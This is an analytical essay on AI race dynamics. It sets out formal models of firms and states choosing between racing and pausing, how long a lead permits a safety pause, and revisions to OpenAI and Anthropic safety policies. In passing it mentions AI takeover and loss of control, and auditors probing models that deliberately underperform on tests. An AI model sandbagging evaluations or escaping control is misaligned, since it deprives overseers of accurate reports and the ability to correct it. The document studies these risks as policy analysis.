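Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a government-backed project that put safety first could encourage private firms to be more careful. A firm could have a similar effect by convincingly committing to go more slowly.

Such a commitment could reduce the danger even if a rival took advantage of it. In the earlier two-team example, with a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, racing leaves the leader with a safety of 0.4. If the leader instead committed to complete safety, the follower would overtake it with a safety of almost 0.8, and the chance of disaster would fall from 60% to about 20%. The leader would lose the race but be almost as well off, because the follower's safe AI would be worth half as much to it as its own but would be almost twice as likely. At an enmity of 1, though, the leader would get nothing from the follower's success, so it would have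 no reason to make the commitment.

### What a single choice leaves out

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team chooses a safety level once. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) point out in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* that the firms in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model do the same. Real companies, however, can change their plans every month. A leader could slow down to see whether its rivals do too, and speed up again if they don't. Such responses can make restraint worthwhile even for a company that cares only about its own interests.

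The teams in the model also choose only once, so they can't learn as they go. They can't discover halfway through that safety is easier than they thought, or run a small experiment before a dangerous one. In reality, an early accident that did limited damage might make everyone more careful, but the model's only outcomes are complete success and complete disaster.

The teams also cannot make agreements, although both could gain from one. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader would win whether the teams raced or both chose complete safety, but racing is worth 0.4 to the leader and 0.2 to the follower, while complete safety would be worth 1 and 0.5. The follower would still be tempted to cheat, because it could win with a safety level just under 0.8 if the leader kept its promise. The leader would therefore have to detect cheating early enough to respond.

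When enmity is 1, the follower gets nothing from either the race or the agreement, so the leader would have to offer something more. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) studies a bargain in which the leader shares other technical discoveries and the follower gives up the dangerous technology. Summarising this work, Jensen and colleagues write that the leader has a reason to offer such a deal only if the follower isn't too close behind.

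## When rivals can watch and answer each other

Some heads of AI companies say they would slow down if their competitors did too. In January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would join it, and he answered "I think so". Amodei agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) quote both men in *Racing to Ruin* and ask what such coordination would require.

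### A safety threshold that moves

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that can change how fast they advance their AI at any moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). Safety research raises a capability threshold at a fixed speed *g*, between 0 and 1. There is no danger as long as the more capable firm stays at or below the threshold. Once that firm is above it, both firms face a hazard, which is the chance per unit of time that a disaster happens, given that it hasn't happened yet. The hazard can grow as that firm moves further above the threshold, and a disaster ends both firms' profits for good.

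A firm's profit grows with its own capability at a rate α and shrinks with its rival's capability at a rate β. If α is 0.4 and β is 0.2, a year of full-speed progress by one firm raises its profit by 49% and cuts its rival's by 18%. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more when they advance together.

Each firm can follow one of two plans. Under the racing plan, a firm always goes at full speed. Under the pacing plan, a firm that is behind goes at full speed until it catches up. A firm that is ahead may keep going for a while, but then pauses until either the threshold or its rival reaches it. Two pacing firms that are level with each other and with the threshold both advance at speed *g*, so they stay out of danger.

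The arithmetic is easiest if the hazard has the same value, λ, everywhere above the threshold. Suppose both firms race for a short time *t* when they could have paced. They end up (1 − *g*)*t* further ahead, which raises their profits by a fraction (α − β)(1 − *g*)*t*, but they also run a risk of about λ*t* of losing everything. Pacing together is therefore worth at least as much as racing together when:

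λ ≥ (1 − *g*)(α − β)

With *g* at 0.5 and the values of α and β above, this comes to 0.1 a year, or about a 9.5% chance of disaster each year. If the firms discount future profits at 30% a year, pacing is worth 5 times their current yearly profit. Racing is worth 6.7 times that profit at a hazard of 0.05, 5 times at 0.1 (the same as pacing), and 4 times at 0.15. All these values are invented, and no one has measured them for real AI companies.

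### Why the better outcome isn't guaranteed

A pair of plans is an equilibrium if neither firm can gain by changing its plan while the other keeps its own. Once the hazard reaches 0.1, pacing is an equilibrium in this example, but racing is still one too.

If a firm is sure that its rival will race whatever happens, slowing down when the two are level loses it business without making it any safer, because the rival pushes the frontier forward anyway. If the firm is ahead, it can gain some safety by slowing to speed *g* until the rival catches up. Each year of this costs it a fraction α(1 − *g*) of its later profits, which is 0.2 here, and spares it a hazard of λ, so it gains only if λ is above that fraction.

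That gives three regions. Below a hazard of 0.1, firms that start on the threshold won't pace permanently. Between 0.1 and 0.2, racing and pacing are both equilibria, and which one the firms end up in depends on what they expect of each other. Above 0.2, pacing is still an equilibrium, but racing in all circumstances no longer is. When the hazard rises with distance, Fudenberg and Koh replace λ with the constant hazard that would make racing equally valuable, and get the same regions.

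Whether firms pause also depends on where they start. At a hazard of 0.15, two firms that are level and already above the threshold will pause only if safety research needs less than about a year to catch up. If it needs longer, they lose too much profit and run too much risk while they wait, so they keep racing. Firms that want to pace would therefore do better to start before they are far above the threshold.

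Safety research helps most in this model if it raises the threshold faster. At a *g* of 0.8, the two cutoffs fall from 0.1 and 0.2 to 0.04 and 0.08, so a hazard of 0.15 would rule out the racing plan. But research that only makes AI above the threshold less dangerous can make disaster more likely. If it cut the hazard from 0.15 to 0.09, two firms that had been pacing safely would gain by racing, and would then face that hazard every year until disaster struck. In Stafford and colleagues' model, too, a safer technology could make countries less careful.

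Restraint for the sake of profit also doesn't always ensure safety. Fudenberg and Koh find that when firms are patient enough and progress is lucrative enough, both can earn more by taking turns developing above the threshold than by pacing themselves steadily, though this puts everyone at some risk.

### Progress that rivals can't see

AI companies often have more capable models than the ones they have released. Fudenberg and Koh model this as a lag between when a firm builds a capability and when it deploys it. Its rival first sees the capability at deployment. A firm that secretly switches from pacing to full speed therefore gains a lead of (1 − *g*) times the lag before the rival can react. With a one-year lag and a *g* of 0.5, the lead is half a year.

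The rival's threat to start racing is what keeps a firm honest between the two cutoffs, and the threat weakens the later it comes. For the example above, their formula gives the longest lag at which pacing can still hold:

| Hazard per year | Value of racing together (pacing is worth 5) | Longest lag at which pacing holds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6.7 | Pacing fails even without a lag |
| 0.11 | 4.8 | 6 months |
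| 0.12 | 4.5 | 13 months |
| 0.15 | 4.0 | About 3 years |
| 0.20 | 3.3 | Any lag |

Secrecy does the most damage when the hazard is barely high enough to make pacing worthwhile. With a lag, joint racing also remains an equilibrium no matter how high the hazard is. The two economists suggest that companies could commit to revealing progress before deployment, for example by giving an outside evaluator such as METR access to their internal research.

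This version of the model assumes that a capability creates danger only after the firm deploys it. That is doubtful, because a developer could lose control of a system before deploying it. In that case, a secret sprint would also expose the rival to a danger it didn't know about.

*Racing to Ruin* models firms that can stop but can't start again. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both stop no later than the point where the hazard outweighs the extra profit from continuing. In one of the paper's examples, a firm whose rival never made any progress would stop at a hazard of 0.43, but two competing firms could still continue to 0.8. If firms learn too slowly that a rival has stopped, there is also an equilibrium in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain.

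In that model, quicker detection can tempt a firm to wait for its rival to stop first if it has moderate trust that the rival is willing to stop at all. Fudenberg and Koh find that more transparency can therefore destroy an equilibrium in which both would have stopped early, and that a further increase can restore it. A government that sets up inspections thus has a reason to make them fast from the start.

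### Three companies and one prize

Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* estimates how much competition speeds companies up. It covers the period between AI that can do the work of machine learning engineers and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of three companies chooses what share of its compute to spend on capability research for the whole period, taking the others' choices into account. The companies can't change their shares later, so the model is less flexible than Fudenberg and Koh's.

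The companies have a reason to slow down, because safety knowledge builds up with time and makes every later model less dangerous. Gan works out how much an extra month of delay would have to reduce the cumulative hazard (the hazard added up over the whole period) before a company would accept it. For a racing company the answer is about 0.083, which has three parts:

- 0.0025 for discounting, because the company gets its profits a month later
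- 0.005 because the company ignores what a disaster would cost its two rivals
- 0.075 for the contest, because a month's delay makes the company less likely to win the commercial prize

A common rule that gave every company the same research share would leave only the first part. One of them would win the prize anyway, so nobody would gain by hurrying. The results differ enormously:

| Situation | Compute spent on capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
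|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two companies race | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three companies, with no prize for speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |
| Common rule that can add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

These figures are for companies that each spend 5% of their compute on safety. If the common rule also raised that share to 25%, the chance of catastrophe would fall to 4.1%. Without a common rule, raising the share to 25% would lower the chance only to 54%, partly because the companies would respond by racing harder. Safety audits like those in the White House's voluntary accord would therefore leave most of the danger in place.

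One company can't do much alone. If it adopted the 0.06% share, its rivals would cut theirs only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe would still be 57%. In theory, publishing every finding immediately would work much better, because no company could get ahead of the others and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. In practice, companies publish late and keep some research private, and foreign rivals can read what they publish.

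### What the 69 months depend on

A research share of 0.06% sounds like a complete halt, yet the period becomes less than four times as long. In Gan's scenario, compute doubles every six months, and four times as much research compute makes progress only twice as fast. If *x* is the research share in per cent and *T* is the length of the period in months:

2^(*T*/12) = 1 + √(50/*x*) × (2^(18/12) − 1)

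Halving the share to 25% makes the right-hand side 1 + 1.41 × 1.83, or 3.59, so *T* is 22.1 months. For a *T* of 69 months, the left-hand side is 53.8, so the square root must be 28.9 and the share *x* is 50%/835, or 0.06%.

Over those 69 months, the companies' compute grows about 2,900-fold, so by the end 0.06% of it is more than everything they owned at the start. At Epoch AI's estimate of 2.5-fold yearly growth in new capacity, compute would grow less than 200-fold over the same period. The common rule in the model therefore relies on companies continuing to build data centres very quickly while using almost none of them for research.

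The 18 months and the 75% are also assumptions, which Gan took from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then set the strength of the contest so that racing companies would spend 50% of their compute on research. At that strength, a one-year lead over a rival multiplies a company's odds of beating it by 2.5. This calculation gives the strength the prize would need to explain such a fast race, but it isn't evidence that the prize is that strong.

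It is also hard to say how much of the danger comes from the contest, because the answer depends on which change is made first. In Gan's model, removing the contest first lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the improvement under a common rule. If companies first had to count the full hazard from their own research, the chance would fall from 75% to 33%, and removing the contest afterwards would account for only 39% of the improvement. The contest's share averages 65% across the two orders, but that average falls to 44% when Gan assumes a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed.

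No strength of contest makes the companies settle on a 50% research share if the period would last less than about 13 months at full speed, or if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%, so the calibration fails in those cases. When the period is very short, each month at a dangerous level of capability carries so much risk that a company has more reason to hurry through it. If companies learned nothing about safety as time passed, going slower would only expose everyone to the danger for longer, and even a common rule wouldn't slow them down. The case that Tegmark and others make for a delay therefore depends on safety research making good use of the time.

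### Why a worse disaster might not deter a state

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two states that are deciding whether to deploy AGI before they know it is safe. The AGI is worth *V* to the state that deploys it first, and deploying it costs *I*. It stays under control with probability π, and otherwise both states suffer a disaster that costs each of them *D*. If the winner takes everything, the payoffs are:

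leader: π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*

follower: −(1 − π)*D*

The expected loss from disaster is the same whether a state leads or follows, so leading is better whenever π*V* is more than *I*, no matter how large *D* is. Suppose π is 80%, *V* is 10, *I* is 1 and *D* is 50. The leader's expected payoff is 8 − 10 − 1 = −3, and the follower's is −10. Each state would rather deploy first, although it expects to be worse off than if nobody deployed. Tan calls the range of cases where this happens the "suicide region", and it grows as *D* grows.

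Fudenberg and Koh reach nearly the opposite conclusion, since in their model a greater hazard makes restraint easier to sustain. The two models differ in what happens when a state holds back. In Tan's, its rival deploys equally dangerous AI anyway, whereas in Fudenberg and Koh's the rival may hold back too. In the example above, both states would then get 0, which is better than −3. Tan argues that a rival's acceleration is the natural assumption once a race is under way, but the result depends on that assumption, so the model is a good guide only for a government already sure its rival won't stop.

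A state has more to gain from leading if it trusts its own safety work more than its rival's. If the rival's AGI had only a 70% chance of staying under control, following would be worth −15, and the advantage of leading would rise from 7 to 12. A larger *D* would then make the state hurry more. American advocates who want to win because they expect to be more careful than China are in this position, so an accident that convinced them AI was more dangerous than they had thought could make them race faster.

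Tan finds three things that could make a state wait:

- **Sharing the prize.** In the example, the follower would have to receive about 48% of the AGI's value.
- **Liability.** The state that deploys would have to put up 2*D* in advance and lose it if it deployed without an independent safety certificate. No one could make the United States or China do this, and no one could afford it if *D* were the cost of a global catastrophe.
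- **A verified lead.** A state that can confirm that its rival is far behind can take its time. But when the follower sees that the leader is nearly ready, it may rush out an unsafe system of its own.

### When a self-interested state would pause

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* lets the rival pause too, and lets a disaster be far worse than losing. A state gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − *W* if its rival wins safely, and −*C* if the winner loses control. Racing carries a 15% risk of disaster. Pausing carries none, and a state that pauses can still win, though it is less likely to. The appendix gives two conditions for pausing:

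if the rival also pauses: *C* ≥ *W*(1 − e^(−*B*))*q*/0.15 − 1

even if the rival races: *C* ≥ 0.85*W*(e^*B* − 1)*q*/0.15 − 1

Here *q* is the rival's chance of winning when both states make the same choice. *B* measures how much racing improves a state's chances against a rival that pauses, and it is smaller when technological uncertainty is greater. Some worked values show how much worse a disaster has to be:

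| State | *C* at which it pauses if the rival does | *C* at which it pauses even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Equal to its rival, winner takes all | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| The same, with twice the uncertainty | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| The same as the first row, but with *W* at 0.7 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Ahead, with a 73% chance of winning | 0.4 | 4.3 |
| Behind, with a 27% chance of winning | 2.8 | 13.4 |

When *C* is between 1.6 and 8.9, two equal states face the kind of trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman describe. Armstrong and colleagues' one-shot model can't produce this dilemma at full enmity, because a disaster is then no worse than losing, so *C* is 0.

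A lead makes the stronger state more willing to pause and the weaker one less willing. If the leader in the table pauses alone, the follower can raise its chance of winning from 27% to 62% by racing. So both states will agree to pause only if *C* is at least 2.8, compared with 1.6 when they are evenly matched. A larger American lead might make the United States more willing to slow down but China harder to persuade.

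*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* argues that governments increasingly see the danger, which would raise *C*. Its evidence includes open letters by scientists, opinion polls, and the AI safety institutes that several governments set up in 2023 and 2024. These show growing concern among scientists and the public, but the United States declared racing its policy in 2025, after most of these appeared. In the model, both states also have the same *C* and choose only once, so it can identify a pause that would last but not how two suspicious governments would reach it.

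### From companies to countries

Fudenberg and Koh write that their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. But governments and companies have different goals. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that states in a geopolitical contest care more about relative capability than about absolute safety, because defeat by a rival seems immediate while losing control of AI seems further off.

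In Fudenberg and Koh's model, this would mean a β almost as large as α, so that one state's gain nearly equals the other's loss. If β were 0.38 in the earlier example, pacing would become an equilibrium at a hazard of only 0.01, because two states that advance together would gain almost nothing. But racing would remain an equilibrium up to a hazard of 0.2. Intense rivalry would therefore give the two states more reason to agree on restraint, but no more reason to trust each other. A government may also care about its citizens' lives, which don't count in a company's profits, and that would make pacing easier to sustain.

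The results on common rules apply less well between countries, because a government can limit research at all its own companies but nobody can impose a limit on both the United States and China. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) adds a foreign follower that starts six months behind and keeps racing. If the leading country's companies adopted the 0.06% research share, the follower would overtake them after about 13.6 months. They would need a share of at least 0.85% to stay ahead until they finished, and the chance of a catastrophe in either country would then be 72%, not much lower than the 80% when both countries race.

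More safety research would help more than keeping the research share as small as possible. With 5% of compute on capability research and 25% on safety, the leader would keep its lead and the chance of catastrophe would be 41%. Some domestic rules would increase the combined danger from both countries. A monthly limit on risk, for example, lowers the danger from the leader's own AI from 75% to 65% but raises the combined danger to 97%, because it slows the leader late in the period and lets the follower catch up when AI is most dangerous. These results assume that the danger from both countries ends as soon as one of them finishes.

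If both countries paused, they would avoid this problem, but each would have a reason to cheat. In Gan's scenario, a follower that secretly resumed research at the start of a pause would need 12 months to catch up. It would need only 8.6 months if it resumed after one year, and 5.7 months after two, because both countries would keep installing chips during the pause. The leader would therefore have less time to respond the longer the pause lasted, even though the visible gap in capability stayed the same.

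Inspectors would therefore have to detect cheating ever faster, at a rising cost. With the values Gan chose, after 18.9 months inspections would cost more than the agreement was worth to either country. Halving the cost of inspections would extend this to 31.8 months. If the follower had as much compute as the leader, it would already be able to catch up within 4.4 months at the start, and the two countries couldn't reach an agreement at the original inspection cost. Since the time to respond shrinks only because compute keeps growing, a pause that also limited new data centres could last longer than one that limited research alone.

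## Whether a lead is spent on safety

Many advocates of racing think that the safest way to reach transformative AI is with a wide lead. They argue that only a country that is far ahead can slow down when its systems become dangerous. If they are right, more compute and tighter export controls both strengthen America and make AI safer.

### The case for a margin

Aschenbrenner makes the fullest argument that a lead gives a country time for safety work in Situational Awareness. He expects the worst danger during an "intelligence explosion", when AI systems take over AI research and go from roughly human ability to far beyond it within months. Developers might then need to stop for six months to make sure they can still control their systems, or move much of their compute to alignment research. He thinks a country with a two-year lead could use part of it this way, but one with a two-month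 lead would almost certainly keep racing.

He also thinks a clear lead could end the race. Once China saw that it was going to lose, the United States would promise not to interfere in its affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, and China would accept safety rules in return. He doubts that a treaty could work earlier, because if a few months' lead in AI is decisive, a country could win the race by cheating. The superpowers could cut their arsenals safely in the 1980s because each kept thousands of warheads, so neither would have gained much by cheating.

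Anthropic argues that a neck-and-neck race would push companies to release models without prudent testing and make governments reluctant to regulate. But in its favourable scenario for 2028, the American lead is still growing, which suggests that nobody is using the lead to pause.

For a lead to make AI safer, four things have to be true:

1. The leader knows roughly how long its lead is.
2. The lead doesn't leak away during the pause.
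3. The extra time reduces the danger.
4. Someone has both the authority and the wish to stop.

### How long a pause could last

Suppose the United States is nine months ahead of China. Company A is the American leader, and company B is two months behind it. Everyone moves at the same speed, and nobody copies anybody.

If A pauses alone, B passes it after two months. A can stay paused for longer, but the most advanced American AI will then come from B, which hasn't paused. A's pause delays the American frontier by two months at most, and the American lead over China falls from nine months to seven. If all American companies pause on the same day, they have nine months before China catches up.

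They could also slow down instead of stopping. At half speed, the nine-month lead would last 18 months, during which they would make nine months' progress. The delay is nine months either way, so a country can use up its lead all at once or gradually.

Gan's model, with its 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, gives a rough idea of what such delays might achieve. If companies pause for *L* months at the start of the dangerous period and continue their safety research, the total hazard is:

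*H* = 0.027 × (1 − e^(−0.086*L*)) + 1.386 × e^(−0.086*L*)

The total hazard, *H*, is the danger from existing models during the pause plus the danger afterwards, which falls by about 8% for each month of safety research. The chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*).

| Who pauses | Delay to the American frontier | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | None | 75% |
| Company A alone | 2 months | 69% |
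| All American companies, keeping three months' lead in reserve | 6 months | 57% |
| All American companies, until China catches up | 9 months | 48% |
| The same, with China moving at two-thirds of its usual speed | 13.5 months | 36% |

The percentages leave out any danger from Chinese AI. They also assume that A and B share what they learn about safety.

If the government ordered a joint pause starting on a certain date, company A would keep its two-month lead over company B. If the pause instead started when each company reached a certain level of capability, B would have time to catch up, so A would probably prefer a date.

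### Uncertain and leaking leads

Estimates of the American lead have ranged from four to 14 months. If the United States paused for nine months because it believed it was nine months ahead, but its lead was really five months, it would finish four months behind. A cautious government would plan around the lowest plausible figure, so uncertainty alone could keep it from using several months of its lead for safety.

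The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) proposes that auditors test the models companies use internally. To catch models that deliberately underperform, auditors could train them further on AI research tasks and see whether hidden ability appears. Washington would learn much more about its own companies, but nothing about unreleased Chinese models.

If American companies halted, China would slow down too, because its companies would have no new American models to distil and fewer new methods to copy. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead in capability at four to eight months but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up after a halt. These figures imply that China would move at between one-third and two-thirds of its usual speed, so the table includes a case in which China progresses more slowly.

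A pause in AI development could end on its first day if an AI company's work were stolen. Aschenbrenner fears that a thief willing to take more risks could then reach superintelligence before the United States, so he wants to lock down the companies.

The AI Futures Project agrees that the companies are far from secure against foreign governments, but sees this as a reason to slow down. If the companies raced to superhuman AI with weak security, China could have it almost immediately. If they slowed capability research while rushing to improve security, they might have a larger lead when it mattered most. This seems right as long as they can improve security during the slowdown.

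### When the extra time helps

The numbers in the pause table depend on an assumption about how much a pause achieves. The AI Futures Project judged, as an example, that good regulation could cut the chance of an AI takeover from 75% to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead. Gan assumed that a 12-month pause would have the same effect, and used this to work out how quickly safety research would have to reduce the danger, a rate no one has measured.

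The timing of a pause could matter as much as its length. In Gan's model, part of the danger comes from training more capable models and part from running existing ones, and a pause stops only the training. By the model's formulas, a 12-month pause at the start of the dangerous period would cut the chance of catastrophe to 40%. The same pause at the midpoint in capability, about 15 months into an 18-month period, would cut it only to about 67%, because companies would spend the year running a much more dangerous model. If they also shut that model down and could continue their safety research without it, the chance would be about 51%.

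Gan's main calculation assumes that a month of safety research is equally productive at every level of capability. The AI Futures Project, by contrast, thinks later months are more valuable, because more capable AI can do more of the research. Which view is right depends largely on whether people can trust research by the systems they are trying to make safe, and a leader that saves its whole lead for the end is assuming they can.

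### Who could order a stop

In the pause example, company A can pause for two months and the American government for nine. Greenblatt (2025) similarly estimates in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* that one leading company could provide two to nine months for safety work, the US government one to three years, and strong international cooperation ten years.

Even a short slowdown would need unusual leaders. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* describes a plan for a single company. The plan assumes that a responsible company is ahead and that its leaders will accept very costly measures, such as slowing down for several months. Competitors would gain customers in the meantime, and Gan finds that one company's restraint achieves much less than a rule that applies to all companies.

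The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could impose such a rule on American companies now, with little preparation. It suggests four kinds:

- **A temporary pause.** Companies use all their compute to serve customers, which leaves none for training.
- **Minimum shares of compute.** They use at least 70% for customers and 25% for safety research, and publish the results and most of the code. A company then has little reason to disguise capability research as safety research, because its competitors would get the results free.
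- **Older models for AI research.** Companies automate their research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier.
- **A limit on risk.** Independent assessors with access to each company estimate its danger, and the company has to stay below a set level, such as a 1% chance of existential catastrophe a month.

Fixed shares of compute are fairly easy to check, but most of the extra time they gain comes while AI is still relatively weak. A limit on risk could slow companies when the danger is highest and reward them for choosing safer designs. But it would depend on assessors' judgement, which companies would try to influence and a government could use to punish a company it disliked.

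The 1% limit is less strict than it sounds. If three companies each ran a 1% risk of causing a catastrophe every month, the total risk would be about 42% over 18 months and 60% over 30. If the limit made companies take longer, it would have to be lower to keep the total risk at 40%.

The group would start aggressive pacing once AI can fully automate software engineering, which its members' median forecasts place between 2027 and 2030. They disagree about whether to start now. Waiting is politically risky because a government that plans to slow down later may change its mind.

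### One national project or several companies

Aschenbrenner doubts that regulation could move fast enough. In "The Project," part IV of *Situational Awareness*, he predicts that the government will take charge of American AI by 2027 or 2028. The leading companies would merge more or less voluntarily, perhaps in a joint venture like the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would pay for trillions of dollars' worth of chips and power.

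This would remove the difference between a company's lead and the country's. If safety tests gave ambiguous results, the people in charge could delay the next training run by three months without losing ground to a domestic competitor. Aschenbrenner admits he isn't confident the government would do this competently, but he thinks relying on start-ups would be worse.

In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson say that merging Western AGI projects into one is probably harmful on balance, though they are very uncertain. A merger would reduce racing between American companies, but regulation could do some of that too. Companies also sometimes compete to look responsible, by publishing safety research or finding faults in one another's systems, and a merger would end this.

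Security is a better argument for a single project. Aschenbrenner thinks only a government can provide the vetting, monitoring and physical protection needed to keep out Chinese spies. Forethought agrees that one project would be harder to steal from, but it would also attract earlier and more serious attacks. The government could instead help several companies protect themselves, or require them to.

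Aschenbrenner and the pair Hadshar and Davidson disagree most about power. Aschenbrenner argues that no company head should control something like a nuclear arsenal, and that courts, Congress and the military's own traditions have long kept government power in check. He suggests that the Senate confirm the project's key officials. Hadshar and Davidson reply that a merger would remove many of the outsiders who could notice abuse, such as someone secretly training the AI to be loyal to them. Competing companies also have to sell good AI to the public to survive, whereas a single project could keep its best systems to itself. Its leaders could promise not to, but that promise would become easier to break as they gained power.

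A merger might not make a pause more likely. Pooling all the country's compute could lengthen its lead, but China might respond by merging its own companies, perhaps more efficiently, or by blockading Taiwan. And although a national project would give the government the authority to pause, stopping at the crucial moment would be politically harder if the government had justified the project as a way to beat China.

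Some designs fall between a single central project and competing companies. A central project could do only the basic training and safety testing, then let companies adapt and sell the models. Or several companies could continue to compete but need a central body's approval to train much more capable models. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) favors a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies, which would give more governments a say.

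How people weigh these options depends partly on how likely they think AI is to escape control. Hadshar and Davidson put the risk of disaster from misaligned AI below 10%, so they give a lot of weight to the danger of a coup or dictatorship. Someone who puts the risk from misaligned AI at 75% has more reason to accept concentrated power if it makes a pause possible.

### Slowing down together

The AI Futures Project takes the risk of losing control of AI very seriously but doesn't want a single project either. Its main plan, *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, is a detailed scenario in which American and Chinese leaders agree to slow down, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The group presents it as a recommendation, not a forecast. The plan's six authors include Greenblatt and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher.

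According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the plan would slow research, make AI companies more transparent and spread power across more companies and countries. Companies would have to publish all their AI research, which would make the agreement easier to check and, as in Gan's model, give each company less reason to race. Progress would still be fast by ordinary standards. Kokotajlo said in the 80,000 Hours interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* that the economy might double in size every year.

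An agreement of this kind allows a longer delay than any plausible lead. In the pause example, the United States has only nine months because China keeps developing AI. If both countries halved their speed, the United States would still be ahead when they finished, and the delay could continue for as long as both kept to the agreement. The lead would then mainly be insurance against China cheating. The plan depends on a level of trust and inspection that the two countries don't have, so the group also wants rules that the United States could adopt alone.

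### Does chasing a lead use up the time?

Critics object that a country has to hurry to gain a lead, and so loses the time the lead was meant to provide. Whether this happens depends on how much its rival speeds up as a result.

Suppose the United States would reach a dangerous level of AI in 36 months and China in 45. A huge building programme then brings the American date forward by a year, to month 24:

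| Effect on China | China arrives | American lead | Time lost before China arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Month 45 | 21 months | None |
| It gains 8 months | Month 37 | 13 months | 8 months |
| It gains 12 months | Month 33 | 9 months | 12 months |

If China gains nothing, the United States can pause for 21 months without losing any time to prepare. If China gains eight months, the American lead grows by only four, and everyone has eight months less to prepare. That might still be worthwhile if researchers learn much more from studying nearly dangerous systems than from today's. If China gains the full year, the programme only makes the danger arrive sooner.

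Because Chinese companies learn a great deal from American models and methods, much of any American acceleration probably reaches them too. Better security and chip controls avoid this problem because they lengthen the lead by slowing China down. The objection is therefore much stronger against building faster than against protecting what the United States already has.

Advocates reply that a rival with few scruples would race whatever America did, so holding back would only let the less careful side win. That is a good reason to keep some lead, but not a good reason to spend none of it on safety. Under the AI Futures Project's domestic rules, the United States would speed up again if China were about to overtake it. China might also choose to slow down, since its government has its own reasons to fear losing control of AI.

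The rival may also react to the lead itself. *Please don't win the AI race* compares an American superintelligence to a Cold War device that could shoot down every Soviet nuclear weapon. In *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, a guest post for the AI Futures Project, Nick Marsh describes a plan to "burn the lead". The US government would build a lead of at least a year, spend it on automated alignment research and sabotage Chinese projects that didn't cooperate. Marsh thinks this could start a world war and much prefers an agreement with China. A longer American lead might make China more interested in one, but it could also make the United States less interested.

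The nearest historical example of a long lead is the four-year American monopoly on the atomic bomb, which the United States didn't use to prevent an arms race. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025) points out that the race that followed brought the country closer to destruction than it had ever been. President Kennedy put the odds of disaster in the Cuban Missile Crisis at between one in three and even. Aschenbrenner cites nuclear weapons in support of his side, because American power later backed the treaty that limited their spread. But the United States and the Soviet Union drafted that treaty together in the 1960s, long after the American monopoly ended.

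## What competition has done to safety work in practice

The formal models predict that close competition makes developers less careful. This is hard to check against real companies, because they rarely reveal how much compute, staff and time they devote to safety. Outsiders mostly have to rely on indirect signs, such as the companies' published safety policies and how easily people can misuse their models.

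### OpenAI's clause about rivals

Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI won't release a model that reaches a "High" level of dangerous capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. A model that reaches the "Critical" level needs safeguards even during development.

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause saying it "may adjust" its own requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed and announce the adjustment publicly. It would also have to judge that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

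The condition about overall risk is weaker than it looks. Suppose a rival's unprotected model creates a 2% chance of a catastrophe each year, and looser safeguards at OpenAI would add 0.1 percentage points. OpenAI could reasonably call that a small increase. But if five companies each loosened their safeguards by the same amount for the same reason, they would together raise the risk by a quarter, to 2.5%.

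The clause shows that OpenAI expected competition to affect its safeguards, but not that competition has affected them. If OpenAI ever uses the clause, it will have to say so, which would give outsiders much better evidence. OpenAI added the clause three months after DeepSeek released R1, which may reflect pressure from China, but the clause covers American competitors too. Other changes in the same update had no obvious connection to rivals. For example, OpenAI stopped requiring tests of whether its models could spread disinformation, according to Fortune (2025).

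### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic made a stronger promise in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, released in 2023. The company said it would not train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptably low. This meant pausing if the safeguards weren't ready in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The commitment remained in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), but the company dropped it in February 2026.

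The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lists changes in both directions:

| Date | Version | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 2.0 | Allows six months of improvements to a model between full assessments, up from three; adds a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research |
| March 2025 | 2.1 | Adds a threshold for help with weapons development; drops a promise to design tests for each safety level in advance |
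| May 2025 | 2.2 | No longer requires its current security standard to stop sophisticated insiders |
| February 2026 | 3.0 | Replaces the general promise to pause with narrower ones; adds regular risk reports and public safety goals |
| April 2026 | 3.1 | States that Anthropic may still pause whenever it thinks this is right |
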